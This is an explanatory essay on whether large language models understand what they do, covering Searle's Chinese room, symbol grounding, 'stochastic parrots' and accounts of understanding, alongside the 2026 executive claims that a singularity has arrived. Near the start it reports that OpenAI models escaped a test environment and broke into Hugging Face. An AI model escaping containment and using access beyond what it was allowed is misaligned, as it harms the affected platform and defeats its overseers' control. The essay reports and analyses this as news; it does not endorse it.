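# Do Language Models Understand What They Do, and Is a Singularity Near?

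## What is being claimed, and the terms needed to judge it

A large language model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour comes from learned numbers rather than hand-written rules. It takes in text and predicts how it continues. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. Since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, people have argued over two questions about them. The first is whether a system that writes a sound essay or a working program has any understanding of what it is writing, and whether it can tell what it is itself doing. The second is whether AI is about to improve itself so fast that humans can no longer follow or steer it, an event called the singularity.

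The second argument reached the general news in the summer of 2026. Sam Altman, chief executive of ChatGPT's maker, OpenAI, said in a podcast episode of 25 July that we are now "in the singularity". He added that he had been waiting for it his whole life, according to ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026). Days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Elon Musk, who runs the rival xAI, had posted "We are in the Singularity" on 22 July. In May, Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, had spoken of the singularity's "foothills". Shivam's *AI singularity explained* gives the dates of all three declarations.

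Jensen Huang, head of the chip maker Nvidia, dismissed talk of a singularity as "made up", according to The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?* The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, complained that none of these executives had defined the term. The claims continued in October, when Jack Clark (2026) published in *Import AI 477* a speech he had given at an International Monetary Fund meeting. Clark, who works at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, wrote that "we're in the early stages of the singularity".

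### How a language model is made and run

Developers build a chatbot in two stages, which the philosophers Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, describe. In pretraining, engineers gather text and computer code on the scale of the internet, often trillions of words, and cut it into tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words. The network receives a run of tokens and assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next:

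P(next token | all the tokens before it)

An algorithm compares this forecast with the actual next token in the text. The usual penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave that token. It is about 0.7 if the probability was one in two, and about 4.6 if it was one in a hundred. The algorithm then adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that set the strength of its internal connections, to reduce the penalty slightly, and repeats this over the whole collection. Inside the network, each token starts as a generic list of numbers. Layer by layer, a mechanism called attention mixes in information from the other tokens according to their relevance. This lets the network connect "it" with "class" in a sentence about a student who chose a class because it was easy.

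Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions. Developers then turn it into an assistant through post-training. They train it first on selected examples of requests and good replies, then on people's rankings of which replies they prefer.

Since about 2024, developers have also relied heavily on reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. The model makes many attempts at a problem that a program can check, such as a sum with a known answer or software that must pass tests. Training raises the probability of the token sequences that passed and lowers that of the others. Nobody shows the network how to solve the problem. It often learns to write out long working before it answers, because such attempts pass more often. Where the checker marks only the final answer, this training does not directly reward working that accurately describes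 how the model reached it.

In use, the system picks a token according to the probabilities, appends it to the text, and repeats the process with the longer text. This produces only text, so to build an agent, developers wrap the model in an ordinary program that runs a loop. The program sends the model a goal and a list of tools, such as a web search or a command line. The model outputs either an answer or a request to use a tool. If it requests a tool, the program carries out the request, adds the result to the text so far, and calls the model again. A long task may take hundreds of turns.

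The weights normally stay fixed while an agent works on a task, and only further training changes them. What the agent finds out is kept in the accumulated text or in notes it has saved to a file. A session that starts without these starts from the same network as before. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, quoted in The Week, compared such a system to a brilliant and well-educated recruit for whom it is "always their first day at the job".

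Most disputes about what a language model can do cannot be settled from how it was trained, so one has to examine the trained model. Critics sometimes argue that because a model was built to predict tokens, it only predicts tokens and therefore cannot reason. Millière and Buckner call this the redescription fallacy. Critics who argue this way overlook later training, which optimises the network for things other than prediction, and they mistake the objective that shaped a system for a full description of what it does. Evolution selected brains for reproduction, but brains do more than reproduce. Some limits do follow from the architecture alone, since mathematicians can prove that a transformer, the type of network in question, cannot perform some computations without extra steps or parts.

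### Three things that "understanding" can mean

Someone who says that a language model does not understand what it is doing may mean any of three things. The model may lack a *grasp of the subject*, a usable model of what it is writing about or working on. It may lack *self-knowledge*, the ability to say correctly how it reached an answer or what state it is in. Or it may lack *error awareness*, the ability to tell when it does not know something or has failed.

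Suppose a woman asks a chatbot to cut a cake recipe from six portions to four. It reduces 300 grams of flour to 200, scales the other ingredients to match, and adds that she will want a smaller tin and a somewhat shorter baking time, though not a third shorter. This is fair evidence that it grasps the subject, because multiplying every number by two thirds would have given the wrong baking time. When she asks how it worked out the flour, it replies that it divided by six and multiplied by four. Perhaps it did, but any schoolbook explains the sum that way, and the reply would read the same if the network had reached 200 by a different route. Then she asks which cookbook the recipe comes from, and the chatbot names, in the same tone, a title and a page that do not exist. Researchers call this a hallucination, meaning a false statement that the model presents as fact.

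People can also have one of these abilities without another. A fast typist can find every letter but may be unable to draw the keyboard from memory. A beginner in chemistry may know almost nothing about the subject and be aware of that. So a good cake recipe is not evidence that the cookbook is real, and an invented cookbook does not show that the arithmetic was right by luck. None of the three abilities, as defined here, requires the system to feel anything, so consciousness is a separate question.

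### What a test result is evidence of

Most of the evidence on these abilities comes from tests. Cognitive scientists have long distinguished performance, which is what a system does on a given task, from competence, which is the underlying ability. Millière and Buckner call performance "defeasible evidence" of competence, meaning that it counts as evidence unless some further fact undercuts it.

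A model's success on a test can mislead in two common ways. The test questions, or close variants of them, may have been in the training text, which researchers call contamination. For instance, it is unsurprising if a model trained on thousands of recorded chess games produces plausible moves. The questions may also contain a superficial pattern that matches the right answers, so that a model scores well by following the pattern but does badly when someone rewords the questions. A failure can mislead too, because something unrelated to the ability being tested may have caused it. For example, a model that can do a long calculation will still fail if the test cuts off its output halfway.

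Researchers have tested, to some extent, how language models get grammar right as well as how often. In one test, they give a model the words "The keys to the cabinet" and compare the probabilities it assigns to "are" and "is". A model that made the verb agree with the nearest noun would prefer "is". Modern models handle such sentences well, but they might be relying on some other simple cue. One group therefore trained models only on text in which the subject and verb are adjacent, and found that the models still got agreement right when many words separated them. Another group erased information about singular and plural from a model's internal activity, and the model then made more agreement errors. This indicates that the model had been using that information, not just containing it. Millière and Buckner take results like these as good evidence that models are sensitive to sentence structure.

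A benchmark score, the result on a fixed set of questions, corresponds only to the first of those experiments. Like a screenshot of an absurd mistake, it is evidence of performance. Enthusiasts who cite exam results and sceptics who cite blunders both need controls before they can conclude anything about competence.

### Singularity, explosion and takeoff

The vocabulary of the second argument dates from 1965, when the statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine, in a passage that Marcus reprints, as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines, and Good called what would follow an "intelligence explosion". The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to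 keep it under control". Good's definition is very demanding, because his explosion starts with a machine that already outdoes every human being at every kind of intellectual work.

Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and science-fiction writer, gave "singularity" its modern sense in 1993. The newsletter essay *Is This the Singularity?* recounts his prediction that machines of superhuman intelligence, able to improve themselves, would arrive within thirty years. He called their arrival a singularity because people would have to discard their old models of the world, and he said it would end "the human era". He took the word from a remark by the mathematician John von Neumann that technical change seemed to be nearing "some essential singularity in the history of the race". According to the economics writer Noah Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*,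 Vinge expected the event between 2005 and 2030, so the período has not yet ended. Vinge's word names a consequence, the point where prediction fails, which could in principle have causes other than the mechanism Good described.

Good's mechanism is now called *recursive self-improvement*. AI systems improve AI systems, and each improvement makes the next one easier or faster. This does not have to lead to an *intelligence explosion*. Suppose each generation of AI builds its successor, and the first successor takes twelve months. If each later one takes half as long as the one before, every generation arrives within two years of the start. That would be an intelligence explosion for as long as the halving lasted. If the intervals instead run twelve months, eleven, ten and a half, and then level off because experiments still take time to run, AI is still improving itself, but there is no explosion.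 *Takeoff*, as Fortune (2025) explained, is the field's term for the moment when AI begins to improve itself, and people in the field argue over slow and fast versions. Here, a *fast takeoff* means an intelligence explosion that runs its course in months or a few years.

Few public statements in 2026 use any of these definitions, and the statements do not agree with one another. In January Musk described the singularity as a point of no return at which AI surpasses human intelligence, and LaPresse (2026) reported that he said we had entered it. Later that month, at the World Economic Forum in Davos, he said he expected AI "smarter than any human" by the end of 2026 or, at the latest, in 2027, according to The Star's *Elon Musk says ‘singularity’ is here* (2026). These claims are hard to reconcile unless we can enter the singularity before AI surpasses human intelligence, which is the event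 that is supposed to define it.

Hassabis meant something much looser. When Albergotti (2026) asked him about the phrase in *DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis on what Google AI products say about ‘singularity’*, he replied that, in his interpretation, the word "means the era that we're in". On that reading, the claim is nearly impossible to deny. Yet at Stanford in June, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026), he described it as something people would recognise only ten years later.

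Altman sees the singularity as gradual, an exponential curve with no single tipping point, as The Indian Express reported in *Sam Altman says humanity already in the singularity, warns of AI authoritarianism*. His 2025 essay "The Gentle Singularity" said that "the takeoff has started", but it described only a "larval version" of recursive self-improvement, which he distinguished from an AI that updates its own code with complete autonomy. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, contrasts this gradual view with that of the futurist Ray Kurzweil, who popularised the term in 2005 and sees the singularity as an unmistakable break. Bostrom's view is nearly the reverse of Kurzweil's. He compares the singularity to crossing the edge of a black hole, where the traveller is cut off for good but notices nothing.

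Others used a different test for the singularity. Brian Jackson, an analyst at Info-Tech Research Group, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the Hugging Face break-in did not qualify, because the models had not set their own goals and could not sustain themselves. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) defined the singularity as the moment when machines begin to accelerate their own evolution. It reported that full recursive self-improvement had not arrived, because people still chose the research goals, validated the results and oversaw the computing infrastructure. Huang had said in March that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI at roughly human level across tasks, was effectively here already. That is consistent with his dismissal of the singularity, because AI could reach human level without then rapidly surpassing it.

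Recursive self-improvement is the most useful of these terms for weighing evidence. One can try to measure how much of the work of designing its successor an AI system does, and whether the pace of progress changes, whereas an "era" gives us nothing comparable to measure. Shivam argues that the term names a threshold one can check, because a system either is designing its successor without human direction or is not. That distinction is a little too simple, because AI can take over a growing share of the work while people keep the rest.

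Whether AI is speeding up its own development is also independent of whether it understands anything. A program that tried thousands of random changes to a training recipe and kept whichever scored best might hasten AI research with no grasp of the subject, and a system that understood machine learning as well as any professor might still have to wait months for chips and experiments. People still conflate the two questions. Huang dismissed the singularity and conscious AI together. Jackson's test for the singularity requires a machine with intentions of its own, which is largely a claim about minds. Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter of the University of Sydney, whom The Week also quotes, warn that fluent text tempts people to assume a mind behind it and makes a security failure "sound like an awakening". They may well be right, but that doesn't settle how fast AI research is moving. The two questions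 are connected in practice, because an AI that does research but cannot tell when it has failed needs a person to check its work, which takes time.

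## The view that language models do not understand what they do

People who deny that language models understand anything do so for different reasons. Some of these reasons, if sound, would show that no computer program could ever understand, whatever it did. Others would no longer apply if developers attached a camera to the system or changed how they train it. Someone who accepts the most famous argument, John Searle's Chinese room argument from 1980, can grant that a machine answers every question perfectly and still deny that it understands.

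### The Chinese Room

In the late 1970s, Roger Schank's group at Yale University wrote programs that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying. When asked whether he ate the hamburger, such a program could answer no, although this is not stated in the story, because it used a stored description of what usually happens in restaurants. Some researchers held that such programs literally understood the stories. Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, called this position "strong AI" and set out to refute it.

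Searle, a philosopher at Berkeley, imagined himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing, which he cannot read, and a book of rules in English. The rules tell him which characters to hand out in response to others, and they identify every character by its shape alone. The people outside know that they are passing in stories and questions, and they take what comes out for answers. The rules are so good that nobody could tell these answers from a native speaker's. Yet the man does not know a word of Chinese, or even that the stories are about restaurants. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* puts the reasoning roughly as follows:

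1. If strong AI is true, there is a program for Chinese such that any system running it thereby comes to understand Chinese.
2. Searle could run that program without coming to understand Chinese.
3. Therefore strong AI is false.

Schank's group wrote its program's rules by hand, and nobody did this for a language model, but on Searle's account the difference doesn't matter. He meant his argument to cover every computation, and a neural network's arithmetic is a computation. Given many thousands of years, a person could do the multiplications on paper and produce a sensible Chinese sentence without understanding Chinese.

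The most common answer to Searle's Chinese room argument, known as the systems reply, is that the whole system understands Chinese, including the rule book, the stock of characters and the scratch paper. The man is only one component, like the processor in a computer. Searle replied that the man could memorise all of it, do the working in his head and leave the room. He would then be the whole system, and he still would not know what the Chinese word for hamburger means.

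The philosophers David Cole and Ned Block think this would produce something like two minds in one head. Cole points out that if somebody asks in Chinese, "How tall are you?" or "What did you have for breakfast?", the replies will reflect whatever history and opinions the program supplies, not Searle's own height or breakfast. So if anyone here understands Chinese, it is not Searle, and his ignorance of Chinese is no evidence either way. Searle had already answered a version of this argument by saying that the English-speaking part of him knows that "hamburger" refers to hamburgers, while the supposed Chinese-speaking part has only the rule that one squiggle follows another. He added that if processing information were enough for understanding, we would have to say that his stomach understands too.

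Paul and Patricia Churchland distrusted Searle's appeal to what seems obvious. They compared him to someone who waves a magnet in a dark room, sees no light, and concludes that light cannot be an electromagnetic wave. The magnet does produce electromagnetic waves, but at a frequency far too low for anyone to see. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the Churchlands agreed with Searle about programs like Schank's but thought that networks built more like the brain might be different. Searle's answer to this relies on the same intuition they distrusted. He imagined a man opening and shutting the valves of a vast set of water pipes arranged like the neurons of a Chinese speaker, and argued that neither the man nor the pipes would understand Chinese.

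I think the systems reply does enough to block the quick version of the argument.

The man's ignorance shows that someone can carry out a program without understanding what it is about. To conclude that nothing in the room understands, Searle also needs the premise that syntax (rules about the shapes of symbols) can never add up to semantics (what the symbols stand for). SIUE's *Searle*, a set of university teaching notes, defends this premise on the grounds that the same system of symbols can be interpreted in infinitely many ways. This is a serious problem if the symbols have no connection to the world, but less clearly one if they have some.

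If sound, the argument applies to every possible program but not to every possible machine, since Searle considered brains machines and allowed that some other chemistry might do what neurons do. The argument also covers all three senses of understanding. If a system's symbols are about nothing, the system doesn't grasp its subject, and its remarks about its own reasoning and mistakes are about nothing either. But no test could detect this lack, because the room is assumed to pass every test. Accepting the argument therefore gives no reason by itself to expect a program to make more mistakes than a person or to be worse at research.

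### Words that lead only to other words

Someone trying to learn Chinese from only a Chinese-Chinese dictionary would find each character defined by more characters, which they would also have to look up. Harnad (1990), in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, used this case to ask how the meaning of a system's symbols could belong to the system itself and not be "parasitic on the meanings in our heads". Mollo and Millière, in *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023), describe what is missing as a connection from the symbols to what they refer to in the world.

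Harnad, a psychologist, thought the problem could be solved by building symbols up from representations that are not symbols, such as those the senses supply. Suppose a person has learned by sight what horses and stripes are. If she is then told that a zebra is a striped horse, she will probably recognise the first one she sees. She learned the word "zebra" from other words, but it has meaning for her because those words already did.

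Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, turned this into an argument about language models. They are computational linguists, and by "form" they mean the observable side of language, such as marks on a page:

1. To learn what words mean, a system must learn how they relate to something outside language.
2. Text on its own contains only form.
3. Therefore a system that trains on text alone cannot learn meaning.

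They illustrate this with a thought experiment about an octopus. Two English speakers, stranded on separate islands, send each other messages through an undersea telegraph cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the things the islanders write about, but it is very good at finding patterns, and in time it can predict how one of them will reply to the other. It then cuts the cable and takes that person's place. It handles small talk well. One day the other islander writes that an angry bear is chasing her and asks how to defend herself with some sticks. The octopus cannot help because it doesn't know what a bear or a stick is.

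This story contains two claims. The first is a prediction that a system that has learned only from text will fail when somebody needs help with a new situation. That prediction depends largely on how little the octopus has overheard. A language model has read countless accounts of bears, sticks and emergencies, and can produce ordinary advice about all of them. The second claim is that even good advice would mean nothing to the octopus, and that the islander would supply the meaning when she read it. More text does not answer this claim. *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) still presents text as ungrounded, like other symbols, because what "chair" means to us includes more than its relations to other words.

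Some philosophers and cognitive scientists reply that the relations between words carry much of the meaning. Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill point out that "justice" and "perpetual motion machine" are meaningful, though one cannot point to an example of either. Their meaning comes from their place among other concepts, and text contains plenty of evidence about that place. But a pattern of relations may fit more than one thing. For example, a table of the distances between ten unnamed towns fits both a map of the region and its mirror image. Millière and Buckner also question the reply because it draws on Block's theory of meaning, which required concepts to mediate between what a creature senses and what it does. A text-only model neither senses nor acts in any straightforward way.

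Another reply is that a model's words refer to things because ours do. The philosopher Saul Kripke argued that a name refers to its bearer through a chain of use going back to when someone first gave the name. Someone who has heard only that Feynman was "some physicist" can still ask about him. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen argue that a model's words could refer in the same way, if the model counts as part of the community that uses them. But Kripke required each speaker to intend to use the name as the previous speaker did, and it is unclear whether a language model intends anything.

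Krzanowski (2025), in *Consciousness, normativity, and intrinsic meaning in large language models*, rejects the idea of inherited meaning entirely. He argues that a model trained on grammatical nonsense would be just as fluent and could not tell that it was producing nonsense. But nonsense has no meaning to pass on, so those who believe in inherited meaning would expect the same result, which makes this objection weaker than it looks. His better example is a person who carefully copies Egyptian hieroglyphs without being able to read them. An Egyptologist can read the copy, so the signs have a meaning, but the copier does not understand it. Similarly, even if a model's words refer to bears, it remains open whether the model understands anything about bears.

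The most direct reply is to give the system more than text. ChatGPT and Gemini already accept pictures, and engineers can connect a model to cameras and motors. Searle answered an early version of this, the robot reply, by imagining his room inside a robot's head. Some of the Chinese characters he receives come from a television camera, and some of those he hands out move the robot's legs, but he knows neither fact and is still matching shapes. Jerry Fodor replied that Searle had shown only that a little man shuffling papers is the wrong kind of link between symbols and the world, not that every link is wrong. Fodor seems to be right about this, though he admitted that nobody knew what the right link was.

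The grounding argument thus applies to systems that learn from text alone, and it is much weaker against a model that learns from images or from the results of its own actions. It concerns whether a model grasps its subject, and is less relevant to the other two senses of understanding. A model that has never encountered a bear might still register that one of its answers about bears is a guess, since that is a fact about the model's own state.

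### "Stochastic parrots"

*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper by Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues, gave critics their best-known phrase. "Stochastic" means governed by probabilities, and the charge is that a language model strings together word sequences according to how those sequences combined in its training text, without reference to what they mean. The argument is that pretraining rewards the model only for predicting text, so it learns only which words tend to follow which, and that this knowledge is not understanding.

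Van Dijk (2025), in *Theory of mind in language, minds, and machines*, takes an example from the AI researcher Murray Shanahan. According to Shanahan, when we type "The capital city of the Netherlands is", we are really asking which word is most likely to come next, given the statistical patterns in the training data, though we suppose we are asking about the Netherlands. On this view, we should not credit the model with any knowledge of geography when it answers "Amsterdam".

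Millière and Buckner call this reasoning the redescription fallacy. A good way to predict the next word may be to work out what the sentence is about. Van Dijk adds that models learn to break a sentence into its grammatical parts and to represent relations between concepts, although nobody trains them to do either. He says this does not establish "real" understanding. Still, it shows that the description "only predicts words" leaves out most of what is in dispute.

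Models also do more than recite. Block imagined a machine that holds an intelligent conversation by looking up every remark in a table of all possible exchanges. Millière and Buckner reply that language models differ from this machine because they can memorise only a limited amount of text word for word, and they produce text that their training data does not contain. A more careful critic can accept this and still say that models interpolate, meaning that they do well on problems close to those in their training data and fail on problems further away. As evidence, such critics cite models that solve advanced mathematics but get a reworded trick question about a kilogram of metal and a kilogram of feathers wrong. This is a claim about how trained models behave, so only experiments can settle it.

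A better argument from training, which does not commit the fallacy, concerns what the states inside a network are *for*. Suppose a certain state in a frog's brain occurs when a fly passes, and occasionally when a bee does. We want to say that the state means "fly" and that the frog is mistaken about the bee, but the state could also mean "fly or bee", in which case the frog is never mistaken. A common answer in philosophy is that evolution selected the state for its role in catching flies, which makes the bee an error. Pretraining likewise selects a network's internal states for their help in predicting words, which suggests that their job is to track words. Patrick Butlin has argued along these lines that predicting the next token is not a suitable task for giving those states a job that concerns the world.

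Mollo and Millière answer that pretraining is only part of a model's history. Millière and Buckner report that in post-training people reward replies for being factually accurate, among other things, so this stage can select internal states for representing the world correctly. It would follow, surprisingly, that pictures and a body are neither necessary nor sufficient for representing the world, since what matters is the kind of success that training selects for. Krzanowski objects that human feedback may refine the output, but the system is still optimising a numerical objective, and nothing in it is committed to the truth of what it produces. He has a point about feedback, since people can reward only what looks accurate to them. But the comparison with evolution weakens his wider objection, since selection for the number of surviving offspring still produced brains that can be right or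 wrong.

The parrot argument is thus strongest against a base model, which has only been pretrained. It is weaker against present chatbots, and weaker still against models trained on tasks where a program checks whether the answer works. It is mainly an argument that models don't grasp their subject, but it also gives a reason to doubt their self-knowledge, since a model may just repeat the textbook explanation of how to do a sum, as in the cake recipe. In Krzanowski's view, models also lack error awareness, because understanding includes being able, at least in principle, to recognise one's own mistakes.

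### No body, no needs and nothing at stake

Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter of the University of Sydney note that a language model has no body, needs or goals of its own. In effect, they argue that it therefore cannot understand, because understanding belongs only to beings for whom things matter, and things matter only to beings with needs or purposes. They say so many people think otherwise because humans readily attribute a mind to anything that talks like a person, a tendency Riemer and Peter call "anthropomorphic seduction".

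Searle had noticed a mild form of the same habit. We say that an automatic door "knows" when to open because we built it for our purposes and extend those purposes to it, but nobody concludes that the door has beliefs. He also admitted that we could not resist crediting a robot with a mind if it behaved just like a person. He thought we should stop doing so once we learned that a program accounted for its behaviour.

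An obvious objection to Riemer and Peter's view is that people understand many things they do not care about. A bored tax adviser can understand a stranger's tax return without having any stake in it. Someone who shares their view can reply that the adviser came to understand money and debt because they matter in her own life. This is a plausible account of how people learn, but it does not show that this is the only way to gain a working grasp of tax law. Opponents will also not grant the premise that understanding requires stakes.

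The claim about goals is also less simple now that chatbots do more than answer questions. Butlin counts a system as an agent if it can learn to choose actions because they help achieve a goal over several steps, and Millière and Buckner think many systems built on language models arguably meet this standard. But Butlin distinguishes agency from having desires, which would require a system to acquire a coherent set of goals through its own learning. Designers specify the goals of most present agents, so by that test these systems pursue goals without having any of their own. This supports Riemer and Peter's claim that the systems lack goals of their own, but leaves open whether understanding requires such goals.

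"Anthropomorphic seduction" is a good reason to distrust the impression that a chatbot has a mind, but it is not evidence that the impression is false, because people would feel the same pull towards a machine that did understand. People can also be biased against attributing minds to machines. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Alan Turing was worried about human presumption and chauvinism when he proposed judging machines by their conversation.

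Riemer and Peter's argument applies to present systems and to any later ones that also have nothing at stake, but not necessarily to every machine. The cognitive scientist Tom Ziemke has suggested that a robot might have a basis for emotion and meaning if it had to regulate its own body in several layers, as an animal does. The argument denies that systems with nothing at stake grasp a subject in a demanding sense, where the subject has to matter to whoever grasps it. It does not rule out error awareness as a practical ability, since a program can detect that its calculation has failed without caring about the failure.

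## The view that they understand in part, or in another way

A person can accept many of the sceptics' points and still think that a language model understands something. In *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models*, Mitchell and Krakauer (2022) report a 2022 survey of 480 natural-language processing researchers, 51% of whom thought that a model trained only on text could someday understand language "in some non-trivial sense". The survey didn't define that sense, so those who agreed might have meant different things.

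Suppose a doctor prescribes paracetamol at 15 milligrams per kilogram for a child who weighs 12 kilograms. The syrup contains 120 milligrams in every 5 millilitres. A nurse asks a chatbot how much syrup to give, and it answers 7.5 millilitres. This is correct because the child needs 180 milligrams, which is one and a half times the amount in 5 millilitres. People who think a model can understand would still want to know more before saying this one understands the dose, but they disagree about what.

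### Performance and what lies behind it

*Machine understanding*, a survey by Chen, Grimm and other researchers at Princeton and elsewhere, sorts accounts of understanding into two main families. On ability-based accounts, understanding something means performing well across the right range of cases. On model-based accounts, it means having the right internal structure, such as a representation of how one quantity depends on another.

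They illustrate the difference with two imaginary programs that predict how far an object falls in a given number of seconds. One looks up the answer in a table of past measurements and gets 83% of the test questions right. The other calculates the distance from Newton's formula, *d* = ½*gt*², and gets only 76% right because the formula ignores air resistance. Anyone who thinks understanding consists in the test score must say that the table understands falling objects better. Someone with a model-based account can prefer the formula and treat the score as indirect evidence. Someone who thinks understanding consists in abilities can also prefer the formula, by testing both programs on a time that is not in the table.

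A hospital could likewise print a chart of syrup volumes by weight that gives 7.5 millilitres for this child. Before crediting the chatbot with more understanding than the chart, a defender of the abilities account would change the details. The child might weigh 11.3 kilograms, the syrup might be twice as strong, or the patient might be an adult of 100 kilograms, for whom the same rule gives 1,500 milligrams, well above the usual single-dose limit of 1,000. A defender of a model-based account would look inside the network for a representation that links weight, dose and strength, and check that the network uses it.

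Chen and colleagues describe two further requirements that people add to either account. One concerns history. Suppose an AI therapist has come to know a patient, Alex, and that talking to a different Alex would have left it in the same internal state. If we think it understands only the Alex it has met, we think understanding depends on its history as well as its present state. The other is experience, which seems more relevant to understanding a child's pain than to understanding the dose.

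One also has to say which system is supposed to understand. It could be the network alone, the network with a calculator and a drug database, or the chatbot and the nurse together.

### Inference and reference

Piantadosi and Hill's reply to the grounding argument draws on conceptual role semantics, the theory that a word gets its meaning from the inferences that connect it with other words. Someone who knows what a dose is will infer that a heavier child needs more, that a syrup twice as strong requires half the volume, and that several doses at once may be an overdose. If the chatbot reliably draws these inferences and avoids invalid ones, then on this account it has the concept of a dose, or most of it.

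Millière and Buckner point out that it is hard to specify which connections determine a word's meaning on this account. If all of them do, learning one new side effect of paracetamol changes what a model means by the word. It is also unclear whether the connections in a language model are inferences at all. "Fever" and "paracetamol" often occur together, but neither implies the other, and a correlation can't be correct or incorrect the way an inference can. A defender of the account would therefore need evidence that the chatbot gets from "twice as strong" to "half the volume" by a process sensitive to what follows from what, and not because the phrases tend to appear in the same leaflets.

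A word needs far less than this to refer to something, if Kripke is right that names refer through a chain of earlier use. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, imagine ants at a picnic whose tracks in the sand happen to spell "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". Luke, a friend who is taking a logic class, texts the same sentence. The ants have said nothing, but Luke has said something false about the mathematician Peano, because Gödel proved the result. Luke's one substantial belief about Peano is true of Gödel instead, yet his message is still about Peano.

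Experts can also determine what a word refers to. Mandelkern and Linzen borrow an example from the philosopher Hilary Putnam, who supposed that an ordinary speaker cannot tell an elm from a beech. If she points at an elm and calls it a beech, she is wrong about the tree, but her word still refers to beeches because she leaves it to experts to say which trees those are.

If the chatbot counts as a member of our community of speakers, an answer of 75 millilitres would be a false and dangerous statement about paracetamol, not just a string of characters that the nurse might mistake for one.

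Mandelkern and Linzen answer that the intention Kripke required can be implicit, like that of a child who has never thought about reference. They leave open whether models have one. Millière and Buckner report Koch's view that a model's design takes the place of this intention, because developers build the model to continue existing patterns of use. Pepp holds that mechanical repetition can be enough to pass a reference on. But inheriting references alone does not explain how a model can coin a name for something new, such as part of a picture it has just drawn with typed characters.

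None of this would show that the chatbot understands the dose, since Luke refers to Peano while knowing almost nothing about him.

### Being good at language and being good at thought

Mahowald and colleagues distinguish two kinds of linguistic competence, as Van Dijk explains. *Formal* competence is the ability to use the rules and patterns of a language to produce coherent text. *Functional* competence is the ability to use language in ways that also require thought, such as reasoning logically, keeping track of a situation and working out what other people believe or want. Mahowald and colleagues cite evidence that the two rely on separate brain circuits. For instance, some people with aphasia have lost much of their language but can still compose music and solve logic puzzles.

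The chatbot shows formal competence if it states the dose in a clear sentence with the right units. The correct number is some evidence of functional competence. If the nurse had mentioned earlier that the child took a cold remedy an hour ago, the chatbot could give better evidence by asking whether the remedy contained paracetamol.

Mahowald and colleagues judged that the models of the early 2020s had mastered language but not thought. Van Dijk doubts that the tests could establish this. A person with aphasia can show reasoning without using language, but researchers give language models reasoning problems in words, so the phrasing can make a model's reasoning look better or worse than it is. Van Dijk recommends wording the same problem in several ways and running it many times, because a single answer is a poor measure of what a person or a model can do.

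### Several kinds of understanding

Mitchell and Krakauer, of the Santa Fe Institute, suggest that language models might understand in a way of their own. They describe human understanding as resting on concepts, mental models of things, events and ourselves that include what causes what. Such models are compact and need little data. Newton, for example, explained the motions of the planets by gravity, whereas Ptolemy had described them with epicycles, circles moving on other circles. Language models may instead rely on more statistical correlations than any person could keep in mind. Mitchell and Krakauer ask whether we should go on calling these correlations shortcuts or accept "a new, nonhuman form of understanding" if the correlations could do everything that human understanding does.

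A pharmacist knows that the liver breaks paracetamol down, so she can work out that a child with liver disease may need a lower dose, even if she has never treated one. To show that the chatbot has human-like understanding, researchers would have to find something in it that serves the same function as this causal knowledge. To show that it has the nonhuman kind, they would have to show that it handles such cases just as reliably using correlations. Mitchell and Krakauer expect correlations to work best where people have recorded a great deal, and human understanding to work best where little is known but the mechanism is clear. Routine dosing is an example of the first, and an unexpected reaction to a new drug is probably an example of the second.

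They warn that tests designed for people may not distinguish between these kinds of understanding. BERT, an early language model, did nearly as well as people on a test of understanding arguments, partly because words such as "not" were clues to the right answers. When researchers changed the test so that these clues no longer helped, BERT's score dropped to about chance.

Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, are more specific about what to look for inside a model. They start from the idea, common in philosophy, that to understand something is to see how its parts connect. They then describe three levels of understanding, which differ in what the model connects.

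*Conceptual understanding* connects the different appearances of one thing. The chatbot would need a pattern in its internal activity, which researchers call a feature, that responds to "paracetamol", its American name "acetaminophen" and its Japanese name. The feature should respond much less to ibuprofen. Strengthening or suppressing it must also change the model's answers in the expected way. Researchers have found and manipulated features like this in commercial models.

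*State-of-the-world understanding* connects concepts into facts. The network would need links from the paracetamol feature to what the drug does for a fever and what an overdose does to the liver. It would learn facts like these in training, but other facts change during a conversation. To keep track of those, the chatbot would need an internal record of how much paracetamol this child has had, and would have to update it when the nurse reports another dose.

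*Principled understanding* connects many facts through one rule. A network has it if it contains a circuit, or working part, that calculates the volume of syrup from the weight, the prescribed rate and the syrup's strength, and so gets new combinations right. A network that has only memorised that 12 kilograms goes with 7.5 millilitres lacks this understanding. Beckmann and Queloz call principled understanding "crystallized" because training has fixed the rule. They say that whether a model can discover a new kind of rule while working on a problem is a separate question.

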